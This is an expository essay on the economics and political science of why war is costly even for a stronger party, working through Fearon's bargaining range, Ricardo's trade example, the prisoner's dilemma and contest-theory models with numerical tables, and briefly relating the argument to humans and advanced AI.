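# Why war is costly even for the stronger party

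## The claim, and the ideas needed to test it

War is costly even for the side that wins. Fighting destroys part of what the attacker hopes to take, uses up people and resources on both sides, and ends the trade between them. Two parties in a dispute can therefore usually find a peaceful settlement that each would prefer to a fight, even when one is much stronger. Political scientists and economists start from this argument when they ask why wars happen, and writers on artificial intelligence now use it when they ask whether humans and advanced AI systems would have reason to live in peace. To cover both subjects, "war" here means organised violence, or forcible and lasting disempowerment, used to settle who gets what. The stronger party is the side more likely to win a fight.

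Suppose a strong farmer wants the farm of a weaker neighbour, with whom he trades grain for cloth. If he attacks, part of the crop burns, some of his men die and the trade stops.

The attacker faces five kinds of cost. Fighting destroys part of the prize. He loses some of his own people and spends money on weapons and supplies. He gives up his trade with the victim. If he wins, he has to hold what he took, which requires guards, repairs and workers who may not want to work for him. He may also lose, and then he bears the costs of fighting and gets nothing. Because of that risk, the political scientist Fearon (1995) models war as a costly lottery in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. The cost of war is what a party loses by fighting compared with reaching the same division peacefully, so an army that the farmer would have kept anyway does not count.

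War can be very expensive even for a powerful state. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2025) cites an estimate by Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States alone between 4 and 6 trillion dollars, or 25 to 40 per cent of its annual output at the time. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that is equivalent to paying 1.25 to 2 per cent of output every year for ever. A rich state can evidently bear a cost of that size, and the estimate doesn't show whether the United States ended up better or worse off, because it covers only what the country paid.

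### Three claims about the cost of war

Someone who calls war costly for the stronger party may mean any of three things:

- The waste claim: war shrinks the total that the two parties have between them.
- The loss claim: war leaves the stronger party worse off than it is now.
- The peace claim: the stronger party will therefore keep the peace.

The claim that war is wasteful is almost a matter of arithmetic. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, divides the ways of making a living into production and exchange, which increase total wealth, and predation and conflict, which only move wealth between owners and lose some of it in the struggle. Fearon likewise argues that as long as war has some cost for each of the states fighting it, both would have done better to reach the final division without fighting. This holds even if the costs are small or one or both states expect to gain more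 than they spend. The only exception he allows is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

The loss claim, which the British writer Norman Angell made famous before the First World War, depends on the size of the costs, as the example of the two farmers shows. Suppose the weaker farmer's land is worth 100, counting all its future harvests, and the exchange of grain and cloth is worth 5 to each farmer. The stronger farmer would win nine times in ten. Fighting would reduce the value of the weaker farmer's land by 20. It would also cost the stronger farmer 15 in men and weapons and the weaker farmer 10. Holding the land after a victory would cost the stronger farmer another 10. The table leaves out the stronger farmer's own land, which stays the same throughout.

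| | Peace | War, on average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger farmer | 5 | 48 | +43 |
| Weaker farmer | 105 | −2 | −107 |
| Both together | 110 | 46 | −64 |

The stronger farmer's 48 is nine tenths of the 70 that a conquered farm is worth to him after damage and guards, minus the 15 he spent. More than half of the joint total is gone, so the waste claim is true. The loss claim is false because he is 43 better off. The peace claim is also false if he can only choose between war and leaving things as they are, and cares only about his own gain, because he then attacks.

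The result would reverse if holding the farm cost 60 instead of 10 because its people resisted year after year. The attacker would then end 2 below where he began. Risk matters less in this case than one might expect. If the holding cost were still 10 but he forfeited 200 worth of his own land whenever he lost, his expected gain would drop by 20, and he would still gain from the war.

The loss claim is not enough to establish the peace claim, because the people who decide on a war may not bear its costs. Fearon notes that leaders can enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, so a war that harms the stronger country as a whole can still benefit its government. Peace can also last where the loss claim fails. If the weaker farmer handed over 50 and the two kept trading, each would have 55, which is better for both than fighting. That division lies inside the bargaining range,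 the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war. According to Game Theory 101's course notes, *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War*, such a range exists whatever the odds of victory, as long as war is costly.

This peace is unattractive to the weaker farmer, who gives up half his farm to get it. Hirshleifer argues that both sides reach any settlement knowing that a fight could replace it, so what a country can get by diplomacy depends largely on what would happen in a war. The stronger party may therefore avoid fighting and still not leave its neighbour alone.

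### Trade between unequal parties

In that account, trade was worth only 5 to the stronger farmer. A common reply is that trade can be worth much more, even with a partner who is worse at everything. This reply relies on the idea of opportunity cost. The opportunity cost of a good is the amount of other goods a party gives up to make it. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less to make it than the other party does, even if the other party produces it more efficiently.

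Textbooks still use an example that the English economist Ricardo gave in 1817 in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. One unit of cloth takes 100 English workers a year to make, and one unit of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the cloth takes 90 workers and the wine 80. On the usual reading, Portugal is better at making both. The last two columns below give the labour each country needs to consume one unit of each good, first without trade and then if England makes all the cloth, Portugal makes all the wine, and they swap one unit for one.

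| | Cloth | Wine | Labour without trade | Labour with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 220 | 200 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 170 | 160 |

England saves 20 workers and Portugal 10. Both gain because their opportunity costs differ. A unit of cloth takes labour that could have made 1.125 units of wine in Portugal, but only 0.83 in England. At any price between those two figures, England gains by selling cloth and Portugal gains by buying it. In *The Demystification of David Ricardo’s Famous Four Numbers*, Morales Meoqui disputes the textbook account of the passage and denies that Ricardo's Portugal had any productivity advantage. This dispute is about what Ricardo meant and does not affect the arithmetic.

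The example is incomplete as an argument for peace, because it assumes that the weaker party exists, that it keeps its resources and that the stronger party loses nothing by leaving it in place. Ricardo saw that the second assumption mattered. He remarked that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if the capital and labour that made English cloth moved to Portugal and both goods came from there. On his numbers, two units of each good take 390 workers without trade, 360 with trade and 340 if all the work is done at Portuguese efficiency. Trade is the best arrangement only while resources stay where they are. Ricardo thought they mostly would, because owners feared for capital outside their control and disliked leaving home. But conquest can also put resources under the more productive party's management, and nothing in the theory of comparative advantage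 rules it out. Trade saves Portugal the labour of only 10 workers out of 170. If Portugal could gain more than that by seizing English land and labour, after subtracting all its losses from the war, the gains from trade would not protect England. People who disagree about whether comparative advantage would protect humans from much more capable AI largely disagree about whether these same three assumptions would hold.

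Leaving the other side in place can be expensive too. Trade enriches a possible enemy, who can spend the money on arms, and responding to those arms may cost more than the trade was worth. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite the political scientist Joanne Gowa, who called this the security externality of trade. They also describe a 2022 model by Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, in which two countries trade under the threat of a future conflict. The smaller country gains relatively more from trade and arms more heavily than one would otherwise expect. If the other country is sufficiently larger, it does best to cut off trade altogether. So the stronger party may choose to end trade in peacetime for its own safety, even though the loss of trade is one of the attacker's costs in the farm example. Skaperdas and Vaidya think the model helps to explain the American sanctions on Japan before the Second World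 War.

Insecure property can spoil the gains from trade even without a foreign enemy. Skaperdas and Vaidya model a small country with two equal groups. Land yields oil, and labour yields either butter or guns. Part of the land is open to capture, and each group gets a share of it equal to its share of the guns. Each group arms until the butter it gives up for another gun is worth as much as the extra oil that gun would bring. Together, the two groups then spend half the value of the disputed land on weapons. When the country opens to trade and oil sells for more abroad than at home, the land becomes more valuable and both groups arm more.

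The effect can be sizeable. In an example with 100 units of land and 100 of labour, half the land is in dispute and people spend equally on oil and butter. Without foreign trade, a unit of oil costs 0.8 units of butter and guns absorb 20 units of labour. If the country starts exporting oil at a world price of 1.33, guns absorb 33 units, and the population is about 3 per cent worse off than without foreign trade. Exports make the country better off only above a price of about 2.2. At world prices below 0.8, the country instead imports oil, the land is less worth fighting over, and people gain from both the trade and the reduction in guns.

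### Games and the prisoner's dilemma

What the stronger party should do depends on what the other side does, which the argument so far has not taken into account. Game theory is the study of such situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies.

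A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, as judged by that player. It includes everything the player cares about, such as money, safety or guilt. In the standard theory, comparing different players' payoffs has no meaning.

An equilibrium (specifically, a Nash equilibrium) is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by being the only one to change strategy. This makes it stable, but it need not be good for any of the players.

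The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case of a bad equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tested a game of this form on two colleagues in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of the two prisoners. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a second story that is closer to trade. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each can give the cap away or keep it. If each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other cap at 2, the payoffs are as follows, with Bill's first.

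| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for him either way, and the same is true for her, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each by exchanging. If giving stands for leaving the other's farm alone and keeping stands for raiding it, the table describes two farmers who raid each other although both would prefer peace. The waste happens even though each farmer acts sensibly, which is another reason why the peace claim does not follow from the waste claim.

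The players do not have to be equals. The argument compares each player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs, so it still holds if one side has far more at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the dilemma can remain even if one player has no wish to cheat. Suppose Rose would get only 1.5 from taking Bill's cap while keeping her own, perhaps because she would feel bad about it. She would then rather exchange caps. But she can see that Bill does better by keeping his cap whatever she does, and if he keeps his, she does better by keeping hers.

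The table leaves out how two countries on the edge of war can influence each other before they fight. Bill and Rose choose once, separately, and cannot bind themselves to a promise. Governments deal with each other for years, so each can reward or punish what the other did before, and they can make offers and threats before anyone attacks. Fearon asks what stops them from using that time to agree on a division that would spare both the cost of fighting.

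## Bargaining theory: why a deal can beat war however unequal the parties

Fearon first proves that there is something for governments to agree on, then asks what stops them from agreeing. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, contrast his approach with an older one that looked at what the victor gained. In the older approach, if the prize was worth more than the losses from fighting, the war was worthwhile for the victor, and that motive was enough to explain it. Bargaining theory instead compares war with the deals the two sides could have made. By that standard, a war can leave the victor better off and still be a failure. Lake and Wan report that bargaining theory has replaced the older approach in widely used textbooks.

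### How the bargaining range arises

Fearon illustrates the idea with money. Two parties can divide 100 dollars in any way they both agree to. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 30 dollars to each party, since each wins 50 dollars on average and loses 20. Neither should accept less than 30 dollars, and any split that gives each of them more than that is better for both than fighting.

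The general version replaces the 100 dollars with a prize worth 1 to each side. The stronger side, A, wins a war with probability p and takes the whole prize. Otherwise the weaker side, B, takes it. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, whoever wins. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. The result then follows in four steps:

1. War is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A to A, which is p − c_A.
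2. By the same reasoning, war is worth 1 − p − c_B to B.
3. A therefore accepts any share of at least p − c_A.
4. B accepts any settlement in which 1 − x is at least 1 − p − c_B, which means that A's share can be at most p + c_B.

Any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B satisfies both sides. This bargaining range has width c_A + c_B, unless the formula puts an end below 0 or above 1. In that case the range stops at 0 or 1, since A's share cannot go past those limits.

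The odds of victory determine the position of the range of deals both sides prefer to war, but its width depends only on the total cost of fighting. As A grows stronger, the range moves towards 1. Part of it may extend past 1, where no deal is possible, but some always remains below 1, because A's chance of winning, p, is never more than 1 and fighting always costs A something.

The two costs are fractions of the prize's value. If a war costs A 10 billion dollars, c_A is 0.05 when the prize is worth 200 billion and 0.5 when it is worth 20 billion. As Fearon notes, two states with little to gain from each other therefore have high costs relative to the prize, even if neither expects much damage.

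The proof depends on several assumptions. The parties must be able to divide the prize or compensate each other in some other way, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Fighting must cost both sides something, and neither may enjoy it for its own sake. They must also agree on p. If both are too optimistic, the range shrinks, and it disappears once their estimates of p differ by more than c_A + c_B. Even when the range exists, the parties may fail to reach a deal because one of them has private information about its strength or could not be trusted to keep the deal.

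Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Each must value a guaranteed half of the prize at least as highly as an even chance of getting all or nothing. He says a leader who preferred the gamble would be like a compulsive gambler, who would keep betting until he had lost his state. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like that, though he allows that Hitler may have been.

If the parties dislike risk, the range of settlements that both prefer to war is wider, and it exists even when fighting has no costs. Suppose that fighting has no costs, that each side's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, and that A wins nine times in ten. A would then accept as little as 0.81 of the prize for certain instead of fighting, and B would accept as little as 0.01. Any settlement that gives A between 0.81 and 0.99 is better for both than war.

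### What the weaker side can keep

Since A accepts nothing below p − c_A, the most that B can keep in peace is 1 − p + c_A, which is B's chance of winning plus the cost it can impose on A. B's own cost of fighting affects only the least that B would accept. A weak state can raise that minimum by building shelters for its people, but to raise the maximum it has to make an attack less likely to succeed or more costly for the attacker.

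If A wins nine times in ten and loses the equivalent of 5 per cent of the prize by fighting, its expected payoff from war is 0.85 of the prize, so B can keep at most 0.15 in any deal A would accept.

So far, the winner has received the prize undamaged, and war has not interrupted any trade. Suppose now that fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, which leaves 1 − d for the winner. Suppose also that trade between the two, which exists only in peace, is worth g to A. War is then worth p(1 − d) − c_A to A, and A accepts a peaceful share x if x + g is at least that much. The most that B can keep becomes

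1 − p(1 − d) + c_A + g,

up to a limit of 1. The table gives the result for four cases.

| Chance that A wins (p) | A's cost (c_A) | Prize destroyed (d) | A's gain from trade (g) | A's war payoff | Most B can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

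B can keep almost three times as much in the second case as in the first, although A's chance of winning is the same. The more likely A is to win, the more destruction deters it, because the winner gets the damaged prize. When trade is also included, B can keep more than half of the prize even though A would win a war nine times in ten.

The two farmers fit the same formula. The stronger one expected 48 from war and had 5 from trade, so he would accept anything above 43. The weaker farmer could therefore keep up to 57 of his land's 100, somewhat better than the even split they reached.

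If A has none of the prize now, B can keep all of it only when the loss claim holds, meaning that A's spending and lost trade (c_A + g) at least equal what A can expect to capture, p(1 − d).

Trade protects B less than the third case suggests if A can trade with others instead. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2007), in *Make Trade not War?*, argue that two countries that trade more with each other are less likely to let a dispute escalate, because they would lose the gains from that trade. They also argue that countries more open to world trade are more likely to fight, because they depend less on any one partner. The g in the formula therefore includes only the gains A could not get elsewhere.

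A might also keep part of the trade after conquering B. If it could still get half of the 0.2 in trade from the conquered population, its war payoff would rise by 0.09, and B could keep 0.53 instead of 0.62.

B also loses if trade is interrupted, so it will concede more to avoid war. Trade thus extends the range at both ends, and B's share may rise or fall. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) includes this effect in a model of rivals who negotiate to avoid war, applied to the United States and China. In the model, trade flows determine what each country would lose by fighting, and the concessions that prevent a war depend on that loss.

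The last row of the table describes a side that is almost certain to win at almost no cost. The theorem still holds, but B can keep at most 0.002 of the prize, half because of its chance of winning and half because of the cost it can impose. If the prize is everything B owns, even the best peace available requires it to give up 99.8 per cent of its property. If fighting would cost B more than 0.001, it would rather hand over everything than fight.

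The assumption about gambling is also less plausible when shares are this small. Suppose B needs at least 0.05 of the prize to survive, and dying in battle is no worse for it than starving. Every settlement A would accept is then as bad for B as defeat, and one chance in a thousand of winning is better than none. There is therefore no bargaining range, and B fights even though it will almost certainly lose.

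### Peace by concession

Whether A demands anything depends on what it already has. Suppose A now holds a share q, ignoring trade and destruction. If p − c_A is greater than q, A does better by fighting than by leaving things as they are. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, calls such a state dissatisfied and shows that the two sides can't both be dissatisfied. For B to be dissatisfied, 1 − p − c_B would have to be greater than 1 − q. Adding the two conditions gives 1 − c_A − c_B > 1, which is impossible when fighting has a cost.

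For example, if each side holds half of the prize and fighting costs A the equivalent of 0.05 of it, A cannot credibly threaten war until its chance of winning exceeds 0.55. If that chance were 0.9, A would go to war unless B gave it at least another 0.35 of the prize.

Peace between very unequal parties may therefore mean that the weaker one pays tribute, gives up provinces or submits to the other's rule. Lake and Wan ask why a side that will clearly lose does not surrender at the outset, which would spare both sides the costs of war. In the model Ramos-Mercado proposes in *Reasons for Peace*, the weaker side concedes immediately to avoid a conflict, and a war of attrition follows only if it holds out.

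How much the weaker side has to concede depends on who gets the surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose again that A wins nine times in ten and that war would cost each side 0.05. Any division that gives A between 0.85 and 0.95 avoids war, so B could get anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15.

In Powell's model, B gets the whole surplus. The two sides take turns proposing a division, and each can accept the other's proposal, reject it or attack. The existing division stays in place until they agree or fight. If A is dissatisfied and both know all the costs, B offers A exactly 0.85, the value of war to A. A gains nothing by holding out for more, because B has no reason to improve the offer, and while A waits it keeps a division it likes less than war.

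Fearon's model gives the opposite result. A takes what it wants, and B then decides whether to fight to get it back. A takes 0.95, leaving B with 0.05. B could expect no more than that from a war, so it does not fight.

A's cost of fighting doesn't affect this calculation. Even if A would lose far more from a war than it could gain, B would still have to choose between accepting the new division and starting a war it would probably lose. If the loss claim holds, B is protected from threats of attack, but not from an opponent that can seize the prize first and leave B to decide whether to fight.

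The two sides might also share the surplus equally, which would leave B with 0.10. To apply such a rule, they have to know the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement, in this case its war payoff. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource in the Context of the Classical Liberal Argument for Peace* compares three such rules, which differ in how much weight they give to the war payoffs.

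If the two sides divide the surplus equally, the weaker side, B, gets a larger share in peace the more destructive war would be. If fighting destroyed 30 per cent of the prize, B would get 0.22, which is the 0.07 it could expect from war plus half of the 0.3 saved. If fighting destroyed the entire prize and had no other costs, both war payoffs would be zero, and each side would get half in peace, however strong A was.

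The derivation of the range gives no reason to favour any one of these procedures. A much stronger party is often better placed to seize something first, so B would be unwise to count on keeping the full 1 − p + c_A.

A concession may also fail to secure a lasting peace if it makes A stronger. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) gives the example of territory, which can add to a state's military capabilities. Land that raises p reduces what B can keep the next time A makes a demand. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was the Finns' fear that he would use the islands to press them for more. The Soviet Union and Finland then fought the Winter War, which Fearon thinks both clearly wished to avoid.

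Scholars disagree about whether inequality makes war more likely. Lake and Wan hold that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. Powell finds that power does affect that probability when each side is unsure how costly war would be for the other. A weaker state is more likely to accept any given demand, but it also faces larger demands. In his model, the risk of war is zero when the present division roughly matches the balance of power, and it generally rises as the gap between them grows. A weak party is therefore in the greatest danger when it still holds much more than it could defend.

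Of the statistical studies that Powell reviews, some find that war is less likely between equals, some find that it is less likely when one side is much stronger, and some find no relation between the balance of power and war. Such mixed results would be unsurprising if the danger came from a mismatch between each side's power and its possessions, since a study of power alone would not measure that mismatch.

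### Peace without fairness

One can object that a bargaining range as small as 0.002 is almost worthless to the weaker side. A state that gives up nearly everything under threat may see little difference between that and defeat, even though a battle would have left both sides slightly worse off.

A defender of the theory can reply that Fearon set out to explain why people fight or don't fight, and a settlement can prevent fighting without being fair. If the weaker side submits without fighting, that outcome is what the theory predicts.

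The reply successfully defends the theory, but makes it much less reassuring for weak parties. A weak party is safe only if the attacker is unlikely to win, or expects to ruin much of what it wants, suffer heavy losses in taking it, or lose trade it cannot replace. And if forcible disempowerment counts as war, a settlement that strips B of 99.8 per cent of its property under threat of attack would hardly count as peace.

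The historical record of peace doesn't answer the objection either. Lake and Wan point out that war is rare and that most pairs of states, including some with real conflicts of interest, have not fought each other. This fits the theory, but a pair of states counts as peaceful even if one of them gave in to every demand, so we can't infer from the rarity of war how much the weaker states kept.

The derivation also treats A's chance of winning as fixed and peace as free. In practice, each side's chance depends on its soldiers and weapons, which it has to pay for in peacetime too. Coe argues in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that peace sometimes costs both sides more than war would. When that happens, there may be no peaceful division that both prefer to war, even though fighting is expensive.

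## Contest theory: what arming costs, and when the weaker side gains by fighting

In contest theory, the odds of victory and what the two sides give up to keep the peace both depend on how much each side arms. Each side starts with resources, such as labour and land, and divides them between producing goods and fighting. A worker who makes weapons improves his side's odds but grows no food.

The economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled this choice in 1954, but hardly anyone followed up on his work. Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led a revival of the approach decades later, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey of the field, *Economics of Conflict* (2007).

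### From weapons to the odds of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning. In the most common version, the ratio form, side 1 wins with probability

F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m),

where F1 and F2 are the amounts that the two sides spend on fighting. The number m is the decisiveness parameter, and it determines how much an advantage in weapons is worth. A side that spends twice as much as its opponent wins 59 per cent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 94 per cent if m is 4. When m is low, luck plays a large part in the result.

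The formula can also describe a division without a battle, in which each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning. The two readings give the same average payoffs if fighting destroys nothing and neither side minds risk.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such functions in 2007, so the values of m used here are illustrations. Under the ratio form, a side with no weapons loses everything to a side with a single gun, so complete disarmament can't last in these models. Under a rival formula, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' weapons, an unarmed side keeps some chance of winning.

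### The paradox of power

Suppose that two sides have resources of 120 and 80, and that m is 1. Each unit of resources they don't spend on fighting becomes one unit of output, and all of that output is contested. If neither side armed and each kept what it made, they would have 120 and 80.

In equilibrium, each side spends 50 on fighting, which reduces output from 200 to 100. The odds are even, so each side gets 50 on average. Neither side can do better by changing only its own spending. If one side raised its spending to 60, it would get 60/110 of an output of 90, or 49.1. If it cut its spending to 40, it would get 40/90 of an output of 110, or 48.9.

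The richer side arms no more heavily than the poorer one because both face the same trade-off. When each side has 50 guns, one more gun lets either side capture an extra half unit of output. It also reduces total output by one unit, half of which that side would have received. The gain therefore equals the loss for both sides, however much each started with.

With resources of 190 and 10, the poorer side would arm more heavily if it could, so it puts all 10 into fighting. The richer side's best reply is to put in about 35. The table gives the results for these cases, and for the second pair of resources with m set to 4.

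| Resources | m | Spent on fighting | Output | What each gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 190 and 10 | 1 | 35 and 10 | 155 | 121 and 35 |
| 190 and 10 | 4 | 23 and 10 | 167 | 161 and 6 |

In the second row, the poorer side more than triples its starting resources, while the richer side loses over a third. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) gave this pattern its name. The poorer side often improves its relative position in a power struggle because it has more reason to fight hard, though one might expect the strong to grow stronger. Its last unit of fighting effort captures about 2.7 units of output. If it had used that unit for production, it would have kept only 0.22, because the richer side would probably have taken the result.

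The weaker side doesn't always end up with more than it started with. When m is 1 and the two sides start with 120 and 80, each ends with 50, because the total falls from 200 to 100. At that value of m, the weaker side gains only if it started with less than a quarter of the combined resources.

The third row shows the reversal that Hirshleifer also identified. When superior force wins reliably enough, the same disparity in wealth favours the richer side instead. The richer side can now win 97 per cent of the time while spending less on weapons than before, and the poorer side falls from 10 to 6. With these resources, the poorer side stops gaining once m passes about 2.7.

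A very decisive contest may also end the rivalry. Hirshleifer (1995) argues in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that a system in which everyone arms and nobody rules can last only if m is low enough and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. If the poorer side in the third row needed 8 to survive, its income of 6 would be too low.

### When productivity is a disadvantage

Two sides with equal resources may differ in how much they can produce from them. Suppose each has 100 units of resources, and the first makes four units of output from each unit while the second makes one. Both are equally good at making weapons. If neither armed, they would have 400 and 100 units of output. Under the formulas of Garfinkel and Skaperdas, with m set to 1, the more productive side puts 42 units of resources into weapons and the other side puts in 83. The less productive side wins two times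 in three and gets 167 units of output on average, while the more productive side gets 83.

The productive side gives up four units of goods for every gun it makes, while its rival gives up only one, so the rival has a comparative advantage in fighting and specialises in it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps to explain why kings and knights lived better than the people who fed them.

The result depends on the productive side having no similar advantage in making weapons. If it were also four times as good at that, the outcome would be the same as between equally skilled sides with resources of 400 and 100. The more capable side would get about 153 and the other about 124. The less capable side would still be better off than without arming, but it would no longer be the side more likely to win.

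The results in the table also depend on the assumptions that everything the two sides produce can be captured, that both arm at the same time, and that a gun is equally useful to attacker and defender. A rich side that could keep most of its output out of reach, or strike before its rival had armed, would do better than in the table. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the equal arming in the first row disappears if the sides dislike risk, or if production needs contributions from both. In more general models with this kind of shared production, which Skaperdas began to publish in 1992, a side with more resources is more likely to win.

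The results can change again when contests are repeated. In *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry*, Mehlum and Moene (2016) study rivals who fight repeatedly to be the incumbent. They find that unequal power may make conflict more severe, and that a side with cheaper means of fighting can end up with less as a result. Laboratory experiments have since tested the simpler predictions on people.

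### What an armed peace costs

The two sides don't have to fight once they have armed. They can look at each other's weapons and agree on a division instead. What this saves depends on how they divide.

Suppose that a war between the sides with 120 and 80 would destroy a fifth of all output. If they expect to divide output according to their odds of winning, weapons are as useful for bargaining as they would be for fighting, so each side again spends 50 on them. The settlement gives each side 50, compared with 40 from war.

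The two sides do better if they expect to share equally whatever they save by not fighting. Their weapons then affect only part of the division, so each side spends 44 and receives 56. In this version, the more destructive a war would be, the less the two sides arm.

| | Left for both sides together | Lost from the original 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No arming | 200 | 0 |
| Armed peace, shares follow the odds | 100 | 100 |
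| Armed peace, savings shared equally | 111 | 89 |
| War | 80 | 120 |

The two sides spend 100 on weapons whether or not they fight, and war adds another 20. Most of the waste therefore comes from arming, and only the added 20 counts as the cost of war.

Arming can also end trade before any war starts, so that a later war has none left to interrupt. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider two sides that can either work together to make butter or work alone on an inferior substitute that nobody can steal. If m is 1 and each side has resources of 100, cooperation under arms yields 50 for each. Neither will cooperate if working alone is worth more than 50, even though unarmed exchange would give each side 100.

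The rules for dividing a resource therefore affect how much of it is left. The survey reports that both sides arm more when the rules give more weight to what each would get from war, often without any change in their shares. *Bargaining Versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) likewise finds that bargaining norms have real economic effects. Two governments that agreed to ignore each other's threats would save money, though each would be tempted to make threats anyway.

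War also causes losses that this arithmetic leaves out. Suppose a country's output equals the square root of the product of its land and labour. Two countries with 100 workers each dispute 100 units of land, and war would destroy nothing. If they divide the land equally, each produces 71. If they fight at even odds, the winner takes all the land and produces 100 while the loser produces nothing, for an average of 50. War reduces output here because the winner has more land than its workers can use well.

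### War as a way to end arming

Rivals who keep the peace by staying armed must pay for their arms every year. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that this recurring cost can make war attractive to both sides even when they know everything about each other. A settlement divides what is available today but leaves the rival in place, whereas a victory may give the winner a permanent advantage.

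Their survey gives a simple two-period version. In each period the two sides dispute a resource worth 200, and they cannot make a binding agreement about future weapons. They have already armed for the first period. If they settle, each gets 100 now, and they must arm again before dividing the next 200. If they fight, the winner takes everything in both periods and the loser disappears, so the winner needs no weapons in the second.

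Suppose war destroys a tenth of the resource in both periods. The winner gets 180 in each period, or 360 in total. Each side has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 180 to each. Under a settlement that shares the savings equally, each side spends 45 on weapons in the second period, so peace is worth 100 now and 55 later, or 155 in total. The next table repeats the calculation for more destructive wars.

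| Share destroyed by war | Value of war to each side | Value of armed peace to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 155 |
| 20% | 160 | 160 |
| 30% | 140 | 165 |

In the first row, the two sides together have 360 after a war and only 310 after an armed peace. No division of the 310 could give both sides as much as they expect from fighting, so there is no bargaining range. The waste claim fails in this comparison, because the war destroys less than the cost of the arms it makes unnecessary. The claim still holds when war is compared with an unarmed peace, which would leave the two sides with 400.

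Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, separate the cost of weapons from the destruction they cause and reach a similar conclusion. Fighting can be each side's best choice under the threat of conflict, though both would prefer total peace without weapons.

The same reasoning can apply to unequal sides. In the earlier case of 190 and 10 with m at 1, an armed peace gives the richer side 121 a year and the poorer side 35. If a war eliminated one side and left the other with all 200 every year, the richer side would expect an average of 155 a year from then on and the poorer side 45, both more than under the armed peace. But the poorer side would face a 78 per cent chance of elimination, and a party that valued its survival highly would not accept that gamble for a better average. The richer side faces a much smaller risk and could start the war by itself.

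The richer side's gain from fighting depends on victory ending its need for weapons. If the defeated population resists or a third power appears, the winner has to stay armed and saves less. The two-period model assumes neither happens.

### How the future affects the choice

People often expect those who care about the future to be more peaceful, and there is a good argument for this. If Bill and Rose, who each kept a cap the other wanted, met every week, each could respond to a refusal to trade by refusing the next time. The more they valued later exchanges, the less they would gain by cheating now. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace this approach to Robert Axelrod's 1984 work and note that it could also support agreements to spend less on weapons.

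In the two-period model, caring about the future has the opposite effect. With m at 1 and a tenth of the resource destroyed, peace is worth 113.75 to each side and war 112.5 if they value the second period at a quarter of the first. If they value both periods equally, war is worth 25 more than peace, because the winner saves on weapons in the second period. Skaperdas (2007), in *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars*, gives concern for the future as one reason why parties to a civil war sometimes reject a settlement.

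The two arguments make different assumptions about what happens to the loser. Bill will hesitate to cheat Rose if she will be there next week to punish him. If he could get rid of her for good, the prospect of future weeks without her would give him a reason to attack. A longer horizon therefore favours peace when both sides will survive a fight and remember it, but favours war when one victory can end the contest permanently and the war destroys little enough.

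## Why rational parties still fight

Why do parties fight when a settlement would leave both better off? Political scientists call this the inefficiency puzzle. Fearon argues that it isn't enough to say that no world government forbids war, or that one side expects to gain from it. He finds two explanations convincing. A side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a motive to lie about it, or it may be unable to commit itself to keeping a deal. He gives less weight to a third, that some prizes can't be divided. A large gap in power strengthens some of these reasons and weakens others.

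### Bluffing and the calculated risk

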